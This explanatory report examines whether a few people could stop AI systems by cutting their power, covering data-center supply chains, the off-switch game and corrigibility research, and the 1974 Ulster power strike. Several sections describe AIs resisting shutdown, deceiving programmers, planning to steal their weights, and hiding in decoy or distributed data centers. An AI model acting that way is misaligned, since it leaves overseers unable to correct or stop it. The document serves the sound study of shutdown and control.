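# Could a small group of people stop machines by cutting their power?

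## The claim that machines can always be switched off, and what it assumes

An off switch is any means by which people can stop a machine from running, from a software command to cutting its electricity. Machines, including today's AI systems, depend on people for electricity, networks, chips and repairs. Many people conclude that if a machine became dangerous, a few people could stop it by withdrawing that supply. The Moderate Voice's *The A.I. Peril*, an opinion piece of September 2026, quotes this reassurance as "We can always pull the plug" and recalls that people took the same comfort in the early decades of computing.

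The question matters because of rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. If machines can always be switched off, such a system is dangerous only until someone cuts its power. Bills and news reports now use "kill switch" to mean an off switch that a developer must build or that an authority may order someone to use. According to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic told the BBC in September 2026 that kill switches might have to become mandatory.

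### The argument and its early statements

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine stops when it loses its power.
2. People generate that power and deliver it to the machine.
3. People can therefore stop the machine by withholding the power.
4. A few people can therefore end the machine.

Both premises are true of the AI systems that companies run today, but the conclusion does not follow from them. First, a small group may not be able to cut off the supply. Bakers supply a town's bread, but three bakers who shut their ovens will not starve the town if other bakers make more or someone brings bread from the next town. Second, the conclusion is about ending the machine, while the line before it is only about stopping it, and a stopped machine can be restarted the next morning. Facts about a particular machine can close both gaps, and for some machines they do, but people usually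 leave those facts out when they give the argument.

The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. The talk, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), defended the view that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain. Near the end, Turing asked where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He conceded that people might be able to keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that they would still, as a species, feel greatly humbled. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. Whether or not it was a joke, it offers little reassurance, because Turing did not explain who would turn off the power or how they would recognise a strategic moment. In his other radio talk that year, he said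 he expected the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, entirely rejected the common belief that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). He argued that people control things by feedback, perceiving what is happening and responding to it, so someone who is able to stop a machine may still not know that they need to. If the machine handles data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body.

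He gave several examples. A driver may not react to what he senses until his car has hit a wall. The sorcerer's apprentice might drown while he looks up the spell that stops the broom. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is the most telling example because nothing in it needs to be clever or hostile, and the owner could have switched it off on any day of those six months.

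*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published in Live science in September 2026, gives a fuller version of the argument. In it, a physicist who helped set up the University of Surrey's Institute of People-Centred Artificial Intelligence predicts that AI is more likely to disappoint people than to make war on them. He argues that AI needs electricity, cooling, data centers, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, all of them scarce and often fragile. Interrupting the power, restricting the chips, disabling the cooling or disconnecting the network would stop the machine "in most scenarios". He adds that a real superintelligence, a system that surpasses human abilities, might recognise how much it needs humanity and conclude that destroying its industrial support would be self-defeating. It might also act cautiously because its knowledge of the physical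 world is second-hand, from text, video and sound.

Only the point about supplies concerns what people can do. The rest is conjecture about what a machine would choose, and he presents it that way. A machine that understood its need for people would have a reason not to destroy them yet. It would have the same reason to secure its supplies, or arrange others, before anybody thought of cutting them. He also limits the claim by writing that the machine needs humanity "at least for the foreseeable future".

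### What a large AI model runs on

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very big file of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. Most of these are graphics processing units, which perform many calculations at once, and a large model needs a number of them working together in a data center, a building full of computers. Because the model runs there, a user who turns off their phone does not stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

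A data center normally gets its electricity from the public grid, but most large sites also have batteries, generators or power plants that keep them running when the grid connection fails. Batteries typically supply power while the generators start, and the generators run for as long as someone delivers fuel. Disconnecting a data center from the grid is therefore not the same as turning it off, and different people may control each.

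The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so losing the cooling system stops them almost as reliably as losing power, usually within minutes. Cables inside the building let the chips work together on one model, and cables to the outside carry requests in and answers out. If somebody cuts the outside cables, the model can keep computing but can no longer act on anything beyond the building. Chips, fans and power supplies also wear out, so the machines depend on factories in several countries to make replacements and on technicians to fit them.

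The sceptic's list leaves out how quickly the loss of each supply would stop a machine. Losing electricity or cooling stops it the same day, and a few people control both at any single site. A boycott of spare parts, such as fans, would take months or years to have an effect, and the supply of those parts depends on many thousands of people across many firms and countries.

A power cut also leaves the model's weights, and every copy of them, intact in storage. If somebody loads a copy onto suitable chips elsewhere, the same model runs again.

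### Who makes the cut, and what stops

A small group here means a tiny fraction of the population, which could include operators, officials or outsiders. Operators, such as an engineer who can halt a program, a technician in a data center or a controller at an electricity company, have access and can shut machines down themselves, though an employer or the police may stop them. Officials have legal power but usually no access, so a minister or judge who orders a shutdown relies on operators to obey. Outsiders, such as protesters or saboteurs, have neither legal power nor access. They would have to break in, damage a power line or persuade someone to help, and everyone else would treat the result as a fault to repair.

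"End" is just as vague. It can mean stopping one system, and in that sense the argument holds. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, said that whoever deployed an AI agent (a program that can act on its own) can stop it by denying it computing power. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales judged an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or systems.

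Switching off an AI system can also mean stopping every copy of it. Papernot imagined an AI system that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, on each device. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS said that no single person controls AI as a whole, because so many companies run so much different software. People still supply the power in these cases, but they are scattered, and few of them know one another or answer to the same authority.

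In the broadest sense, switching off the machines means bringing down an automated economy, in which robots mine, manufacture, make repairs and generate the machines' electricity. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay from 2023, describes a hostile AI system that persuades people to build such an economy because it is profitable, and attacks only afterwards. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems with enough robots and industry to maintain and copy themselves if all people were gone. The argument's second premise, that people supply the power, is false for such a system.

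Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a machine in a data center that its owners control with one that has already left the data center. The Live Science piece is persuasive about the first case, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with the second, so both could be right.

### Seven conditions for a power cut to end a machine

The following checklist is original to this report. It lists what must be true of a given group and a given machine for the argument to work.

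1. Someone notices in time. Speed can defeat this, as with Wiener's car, and so can slow damage that looks like success, as with his bottles. False instruments can defeat it too. The computer worm Stuxnet gave false information to technicians at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site, and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines an AI system deceiving its human monitors in the same way.

2. The group finds the hardware. A company knows where its own model runs. Nobody may know where a stolen copy runs. A reader of the same essay suggested that an AI system could keep its old computing centers as decoys and build stronger ones elsewhere, half of them under big cities so that people would hesitate to bomb them.

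3. The group can reach the supply and has permission to cut it. Operators have the reach and may lack the permission, while officials are usually in the opposite position. Saboteurs can sometimes do without permission, but only until the authorities arrive.

4. No substitute supply outlasts the cut. The substitute may be a generator in the yard, or a second data center on another grid that takes over the work.

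5. The people who depend on the machine bear the cut. Dependence here means the people's need for the machine, which makes stopping it costly; the machine's need for electricity and repairs is its own dependence on people. Papernot expects computing power to become a harder lever to pull as businesses and institutions build AI into daily work, because every legitimate use would stop too. Conscious Entities' *The Kill Switch* (2016) considers a machine that organises its work like air traffic control, so that any stoppage is catastrophic, and makes sure that people know it. Back-ups, simpler substitutes and manual working all lower the price, provided somebody maintained them before the emergency.

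6. The machine does not prevent the cut. It might do so by copying itself, by threats, or by persuading the person at the switch. Whether it would have any reason to is a separate question.

7. The machine stays off. The weights survive, and an owner with customers waiting, a rival firm or a foreign government may want them running again.

All seven conditions must hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each had a 90% chance of holding and that the chances were independent. The chance of all seven holding would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. Real conditions are not independent. Early notice, for instance, makes the group more likely to find the hardware before anyone has copied the weights. Depending on how the conditions are related, the chance of all seven holding, at 90% each, could be anywhere from 30%, if no two ever failed together,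 to 90%, if they always failed together. For an ordinary model in its owner's data center, most of the conditions are close to certain.

Officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. In 2023 he responded by listing six properties that make a system hard to unplug.

| Sourbut's property | What he means by it | Conditions it threatens |
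|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Someone notices in time |
| Imperceptibility | People fail to see its growing power or its harmful ends | Someone notices in time |
| Robustness | Duplicates and spares leave no single point of failure | The group finds the hardware; no substitute supply outlasts the cut |
| Dependence | Removing the system damages other things that people value | The people who depend on it bear the cut; the group has permission |
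| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection shield it | The machine does not prevent the cut; the group has permission |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows | The group finds the hardware; the machine stays off |

Sourbut holds that any one of these properties, if strong enough, can make a system very hard to unplug. This fits with the checklist's requirement that all seven conditions be met. The two lists differ on the people doing the unplugging. Sourbut asks who "we" are and how "we" would agree, but admits that he does not develop the question much. That question is central for a small group, so the checklist covers reach and permission separately. It also treats staying off as a separate condition, while Sourbut mentions repair only in an aside, as less relevant to literal unplugging.

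Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw. Sourbut reports that, to keep their systems reliable, they plan explicitly for somebody pulling out the power supply of some of their machines, deliberately or otherwise. A system can therefore become hard for a few people to stop even if it does nothing to keep itself running. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and he thought that emotional attachment to AI systems, as friends or partners, might create as much resistance to unplugging as economic need.

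### Companies, revenue and the sceptic's reply

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares focus on whether operators would be willing to switch the machines off. The most capable models sit in corporate data centers, they write, and it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. As evidence, they cite tests in which companies observed AI systems planning, "with some regularity", to steal their own weights. The companies did not take the models offline, and explained each incident away by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or had behaved like this only because the test was contrived.

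These excuses may sometimes have been valid. If a model plans a theft in an artificial test but could not carry it out, that is a reason for more research, and a company can reasonably decline to shut down the product over it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how companies have treated warnings, which is weaker evidence of how they would respond to actual damage. The attack by rogue AI systems on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, discussed in a later section, is a better test of that.

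They also argue that a smarter-than-human system would hide its intentions until it could escape. By the time the operators noticed, its code could be running in a rogue state's data center, in smaller copies on stolen computers, or on other machines that humanity would not turn off. If a system is that capable, several of the seven conditions fail at once. But the argument depends mostly on this assumption about capability, and a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that any particular system meets it.

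A sceptic can also reply that a system that brings in revenue also brings lawsuits once it does visible harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued against calls to slow AI development, saying that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, NDTV reports. On that view, a company would switch off a harmful system out of self-interest, and officials could order the shutdown if it hesitated.

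The best reply to the escape story is that an escaped copy would still need electricity and maintenance. The rogue state's data center depends on a power line and a maintenance crew, and stolen computers have owners who pay for the electricity. Even *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which argues that AI could defeat humanity by ordinary means, grants that automating the economy would be the hard part. A machine that killed everyone while it still relied on manual labour would be left with an economy that could not run. One of the essay's readers concluded that the takeover would never be completed if people kept control of the robot factories, the drones and the laboratories that could make viruses.

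This is a strong reply to the fear of sudden extinction, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a few people could stop machines by cutting their power. Liability influences a company only when the harm is visible and a court can trace it, so it doesn't help with Wiener's problem of learning too late. The crew at the rogue state's data center could cut the power, but they work for that state and may not want to. Even a well-hidden machine would eventually need spare parts and skilled labour, but thousands of people in many countries would have to withhold them together and keep doing so.

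## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept being switched off

Cutting the power stops a machine only if the machine doesn't prevent the cut. Facts about electricity and spare parts don't settle whether a machine would have any reason to interfere. Researchers have studied that question since about 2008, mostly by reasoning about an idealised machine that has a goal and picks whichever action best serves that goal.

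### Why most goals give a machine a reason to keep running

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that ranks its options by how likely they are to produce the coffee will therefore prefer, other things being equal, the options in which nobody switches it off. It need not fear death or value its own existence to have this preference.

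*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show several "drives" of this sort, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Designers may therefore be able to remove a drive, but they cannot assume that a system with a harmless goal will be harmless.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states the argument in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better ones. The machine it describes chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For almost any utility function, such a machine expects more utility if it keeps working than if it stops. The same reasoning applies if the programmers discover that they wrote the wrong utility function and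 try to replace it. The machine judges the replacement by the function it already has, and by that standard the replacement looks bad. It may understand that the programmers intended something else, but it still maximises the function they wrote.

This gives the machine a reason to resist, but other reasons can outweigh it. Disabling a switch may do more to hinder the machine's goal than to help it, and many machines cannot disable one. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can easily make a simple machine stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building other machines that have no button. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes some experiments in which current models interfered with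 a shutdown mechanism while working on an unfinished task. Such behaviour does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

The argument also does not apply to some goals. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) discusses a machine whose goal is its own shutdown, and which would press its off switch if it gained access to it. Soares and colleagues had already warned that rewarding shutdown too generously could lead a machine that cannot reach the switch to do harm on purpose so that people press it.

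### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it, despite the reasons it would otherwise have to resist. A corrigible machine at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

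They looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour in the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button. In an obvious design, the machine earns utility for its normal work until somebody presses the button, and then earns a fixed reward for shutting down. The difficulty is setting the size of the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The machine could mislead them by doing slightly worse work, worth 9, which would cut that chance to 10%. If the reward for shutting down is 4, honest work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while misleading the programmers is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5.

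With these numbers, the machine gains by deceiving people whenever the reward is below 7.75. If a trick that takes the same effort would raise the chance of a press to 90%, the machine gains by provoking its own shutdown whenever the reward is above 10.25. The less effort the tricks take, the closer both limits come to 10, the value of the work.

A designer can therefore try to set the reward at exactly what the machine would have earned by carrying on, a technique called utility indifference. But a machine that gains nothing either way from the button being pressed may have no reason to keep the button working. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, notes that it might take the button apart if it found a slightly better use for the components. Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception. They argue that the machine would still gain by deceiving people,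 so it would look for a method that the penalties did not cover. They think it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

None of the designs in *Corrigibility* met all of the paper's requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems which suggest that machines satisfying some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes the requirements. A machine needs to shut down only in specified circumstances, and it may encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

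### The game and its main result

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) begin with Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments and ask when a machine would let somebody do so. They make the machine uncertain about what the person wants, instead of rewarding it for shutting down.

The game has one machine and one person. The machine is considering a particular action, such as booking a hotel, which is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative. The machine tries to do as well as possible for the person, but it does not know U and has only a belief about it, meaning a set of possible values with a probability for each. The person knows what the action is worth to her, though she could not have written down all her preferences in advance. The machine moves first and has three choices:

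- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it tells the person what it proposes and waits. She either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

E[U] is the expected value of U according to the machine's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so without consulting the person the machine can get the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it instead defers to a rational person, that person allows the action when U is zero or more and otherwise switches the machine off. The result is the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

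Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its expected value must therefore be at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives the main result:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, because the person then prevents a mistake the machine could have made alone.

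For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch, and also a reason not to switch itself off, since it would lose the chance of gaining 10.

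### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the value of U. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. In the example, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. Deferring beats switching off only if e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that error rate, the machine does best to switch itself off.

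That is a safe way to fail, but it depends on the numbers. If U is +20 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the expected gain from good outcomes is 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the expected loss from bad ones is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Acting is then worth 8, and deferring is worth 12 − 16e. Once e passes 0.25, the machine does best to act without asking. In general, for errors of this kind, deferring is best only while e is below the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss, divided by their sum, which here is 4/16.

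A machine that is certain of U expects only a gain or only a loss, so any chance of human error makes deferring worse than deciding for itself. If it is sure that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e). The two are equal when the person is perfectly rational, which leaves the machine no incentive to defer. If she might err, the machine does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think this is always wrong. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

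Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who errs less often when more is at stake, as real people probably do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine facing an imperfectly rational person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

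Designers have to limit the machine's uncertainty, because a machine with no idea what the person wants cannot choose a useful proposal. The loss of value grows with the number of actions open to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine needs enough uncertainty that it isn't hard to correct, but not so much that it becomes ineffective.

### Wrong beliefs and Carey's objection

The result takes the machine's belief as given, but the programmers may have got it wrong. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ describes her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The action is worth either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes that action whatever the person orders.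 In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, she loses 50. Her average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best.

Giving her a shutdown command does not help. The faulty machine still aims to serve her and is uncertain about θ, but it rates the action as good whatever θ is, so her objection does not change its choice. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a machine whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

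Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and then order a shutdown, which stops a faulty machine before it does harm and gives her 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify, overrides the rest of the system, and gives the machine no incentive to remove it.

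*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and three of the four people who wrote the off-switch game paper, is the nearest thing to a reply to Carey, although it appeared a few months before Carey's paper. Milli and her colleagues accept that a machine obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about. They suggest giving the machine a more complex model, because superfluous features make it err towards obedience. They also suggest that the machine follow orders for an initial period while it tests whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on.

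Carey answers that a programming error can defeat the check too. If the software records two different actions as one, the machine will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the wrong action. If the action the software leaves out is shutting down, the machine will ignore every order to shut down. Carey's case is the stronger one for emergencies, because people need an off switch most when something else in the machine has already failed. Milli and her colleagues were asking the broader question of how machines can decide intelligently when to obey, since a machine with a perfect model can serve a person better than a blindly obedient one.

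A machine also might not be trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already aims at a human's utility, and that building such a machine is a difficult open problem.

### A machine that knows things the person does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows the value of the proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and the machine has obtained code for the job. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the machine knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

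| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Her average result is 1. On version 1.0 she misses a possible gain of 3 because she cannot distinguish it from a loss of 5. If the machine instead runs the old code without asking and waits for her decision only when it has the new code, the average result rises to 7/4. The best plan therefore has the machine sometimes act without asking her, even though both players have the same interests and she is perfectly rational.

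Garber and colleagues prove that whichever player knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. If the machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring to the person is as good as any other plan. But giving the person more information, without giving her all of it, may make the machine consult her less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best plan has the machine always wait when the person sees only the first digit. When she sees the whole number, the best plan has the machine run one type of code without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3.

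Garber and colleagues think these examples are worth worrying about even though the person benefits from being bypassed, because the numbers may not capture everything she cares about. Russell helped to produce the 2016 result and also co-wrote this paper, which qualifies it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of this game, but programmers would still have to specify those functions correctly.

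### Neth's case against a guarantee

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is sure to reflect her preferences. The advantage is so small that Rob should stop asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. The rule given earlier produces the same figure, since the expected gain is 40.5, the expected loss is 0.5, and 0.5/41 is about 1.2%. A misleading answer is plausible, because Rob may mishear, and Alice may lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

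Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened deferring to receiving free information, but Neth shows that the two can differ in value. A machine that learns Alice's answer can still ignore it, while one that defers must obey. If there is a 2% chance that the answer is misleading, learning it is worth 40, because Rob will book regardless of the answer, and deferring is worth slightly less. A machine can therefore seek people's opinions and still refuse to let them stop it.

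Some machines may avoid the information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information never hurts, but it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Designers might want such caution in a machine, but building it in would lose the theorem's guarantee. Revising beliefs exactly also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic machine could not be certain of its own future reasoning.

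Neth accepts that Rob should go ahead when Alice is probably wrong, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not need to specify a person's preferences correctly, because the machine would always defer. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

The 1.2% threshold is low partly because Alice has little to lose. If there is also a 1% chance that she loses 1,000 from the booking, the threshold rises to about 21%. A machine that accounts for possible catastrophes will therefore tolerate a good deal of human error before it stops asking. This offers some reassurance about high-stakes decisions, but only if the machine recognises the danger. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A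 machine that is confident in the plan may carry it out without asking.

### A working switch, one machine and one person

Neth also notes that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The game describes the incentives of an idealised machine, so it cannot predict what a particular chatbot will do. It also has only one round, and the machine can learn about the person's preferences only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide whether to act.

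In the game, the switch always works if the machine doesn't disable it, and once switched off, the machine stays off. Switching it off loses only the value of one action, whereas a real power cut may harm many people who had no part in the decision.

The game's restriction to one person matters most for a small group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players could represent all of humanity and all AI systems, but people disagree, and only some of them can reach a switch. The machine in the game defers because the person's choice is evidence about the value of its action. If the machine served millions of users, a shutdown by operators who had examined its conduct would be good evidence that it was doing harm. A power cut by a saboteur might be no more informative than a lightning strike, and the machine would have the same reason to protect itself against both.

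## Two strikes by essential workers: Northern Ireland in 1974 and American air traffic control in 1981

In the off-switch game, one person controls a switch that works unless the machine disables it. The closest equivalent in a real power station is the staff. They can stop work, but their employer or the government may send in other people to restart the station. Strikes by essential workers therefore help show when a small group can cut off a supply and keep it off. In May 1974, power workers in Northern Ireland took part in a strike that brought down the government there in two weeks. In August 1981, about two-thirds of air traffic controllers in the United States walked out, but the federal government dismissed them and kept most flights running.

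Both groups of strikers withdrew a service from people who needed it, and the harm to those people put pressure on the government. For anyone who cuts the power to a dangerous AI system, the same kind of harm would be an unwanted side effect of stopping the machine. The strikes don't show whether a machine would resist, but they are good evidence about how replacement workers, permission and the public's patience affect a shutdown.

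### How the power workers' strike began

In 1974 most Protestants in Northern Ireland were unionists, who wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom, while most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The British government had abolished the unionist-dominated parliament in March 1972 and, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*, found it extremely difficult to replace. On 1 January 1974 an Executive of unionist and nationalist ministers took office. British, Irish and local politicians had negotiated the Sunningdale Agreement the month before, which also proposed a Council of Ireland. Many unionists feared that the council would give the Irish Republic a say in running Northern Ireland.

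On 14 May the elected Assembly defeated a motion against these arrangements by 44 votes to 28. That evening the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) announced a general strike. In *Fourteen May Days*, the journalist Don Anderson (1994) calls the name a grand title for "a very small and informal ad hoc committee". About a dozen people came to its meeting on the Saturday before the strike, including two old men from Omagh who represented nobody in particular.

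The organisers disagreed about how much they could achieve by cutting off electricity. Billy Kelly, a power worker, had thought of using it as the strike's only weapon. Harry Murray, a shop steward at the Belfast shipyard, believed that oil mattered more, and one day in March he walked four miles through the harbour estate looking for oil workers who might join. Andy Tyrie commanded the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist (militantly unionist) paramilitary organisation with about 6,000 members. He doubted that a power cut alone would bring down the Executive, and he told the UWC that it could not strike until he said so. The organisers also had little time, because the evenings were getting lighter. Kelly told Murray that if they missed May, the power workers could not act until October or November.

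### How far and how fast the electricity fell

Ernest Baird, a loyalist politician, described the plan to the Assembly on the day of the vote. He said Northern Ireland was using about 725 megawatts and the men would cut this to about 400, or 55% of normal. He implied that this would be enough for homes, farms and hospitals if ministers shared it out properly, since industry used a third of the electricity or less.

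This was a mistake about how a grid works. The Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), a later official review, explains that the electricity service could not give homes and farms priority over other users. Farms lay all over the country, so supplying them at fixed hours would have meant switching on the whole distribution network. The engineering director explained this on television, but the UWC kept blaming the government for the shortage.

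On the morning of 15 May, most people went to work as usual. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* reports that four-hour power cuts began at 7am and that several large factories had closed by lunchtime for lack of electricity. The power workers had closed these factories even though the factories' own staff had shown little interest in striking. At the shipyard, 3,000 men voted to support the strike and the whole workforce left.

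After three days, the stations were meeting about half of the region's needs, according to *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a newspaper report sent from Belfast on 19 May, and only one of the five was still running. By 20 May the load had settled at about 40% of normal, according to the Department of Commerce, or about a third, according to Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. Many areas outside Belfast now had power less than half the time. Mild weather and long days made this easier for households to bear, and some businesses had standby generators. The government approved £100,000 to buy more, but could not get reliable ones over from England because of transport problems.

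The remaining manual workers at Ballylumford, the station that supplied most of the remaining electricity, walked out at midnight on 22 May. After the UWC called for a complete shutdown, senior managers had some difficulty persuading the technical staff to run the machinery down slowly enough to avoid damaging it. Northern Ireland was well on its way to a total blackout when the strike ended. By then, water and sewage pumping had become critical because too many pumping stations had no generator.

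### Why the army could not run the power stations

The government's emergency plan for a strike like this one was for soldiers to do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in the power stations while middle managers and technicians stayed at work. The army found the troops quickly and offered them at 48 hours' notice instead of the planned seven days.

Once people began to discuss the plan in public, middle managers at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops moved in. If the government sent in soldiers, it would therefore lose the technical staff who would have told them what to do. The chairman of the electricity service and its engineering director advised that soldiers and senior managers could not run the system alone. They also had no solution to the problems of distributing power, and the lines were very exposed to sabotage.

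Ministers faced the same kind of bargain at Coolkeeragh, a power station near Derry. According to Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, about 40% of its staff, most of them Catholic, were still reporting for work on 21 May. John Hume, the minister of commerce, had heard that Ballylumford would close completely if these staff were allowed to work. The region would then have lost more electricity than it gained.

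Responsibility was also split between the Northern Ireland Executive and London. On 20 May, a British minister told the House of Commons that the Executive was responsible for rationing power and that London would only provide support if needed, such as technicians supplied through the army (Hansard, 1974). So the ministers who had to maintain the power supply did not command the soldiers. Gerry Fitt, the deputy chief executive, publicly called for troops on 23 May, but London decided against sending them into the power stations.

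After the two-week strike, the army looked into training soldiers to run the whole system. Its preliminary view was that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough. The review's author worked for the department that had failed to keep supplies going, and he despised the strikers, whom he called a junta. But his account of the emergency plan reflects badly on his own side, so there is little reason to doubt it.

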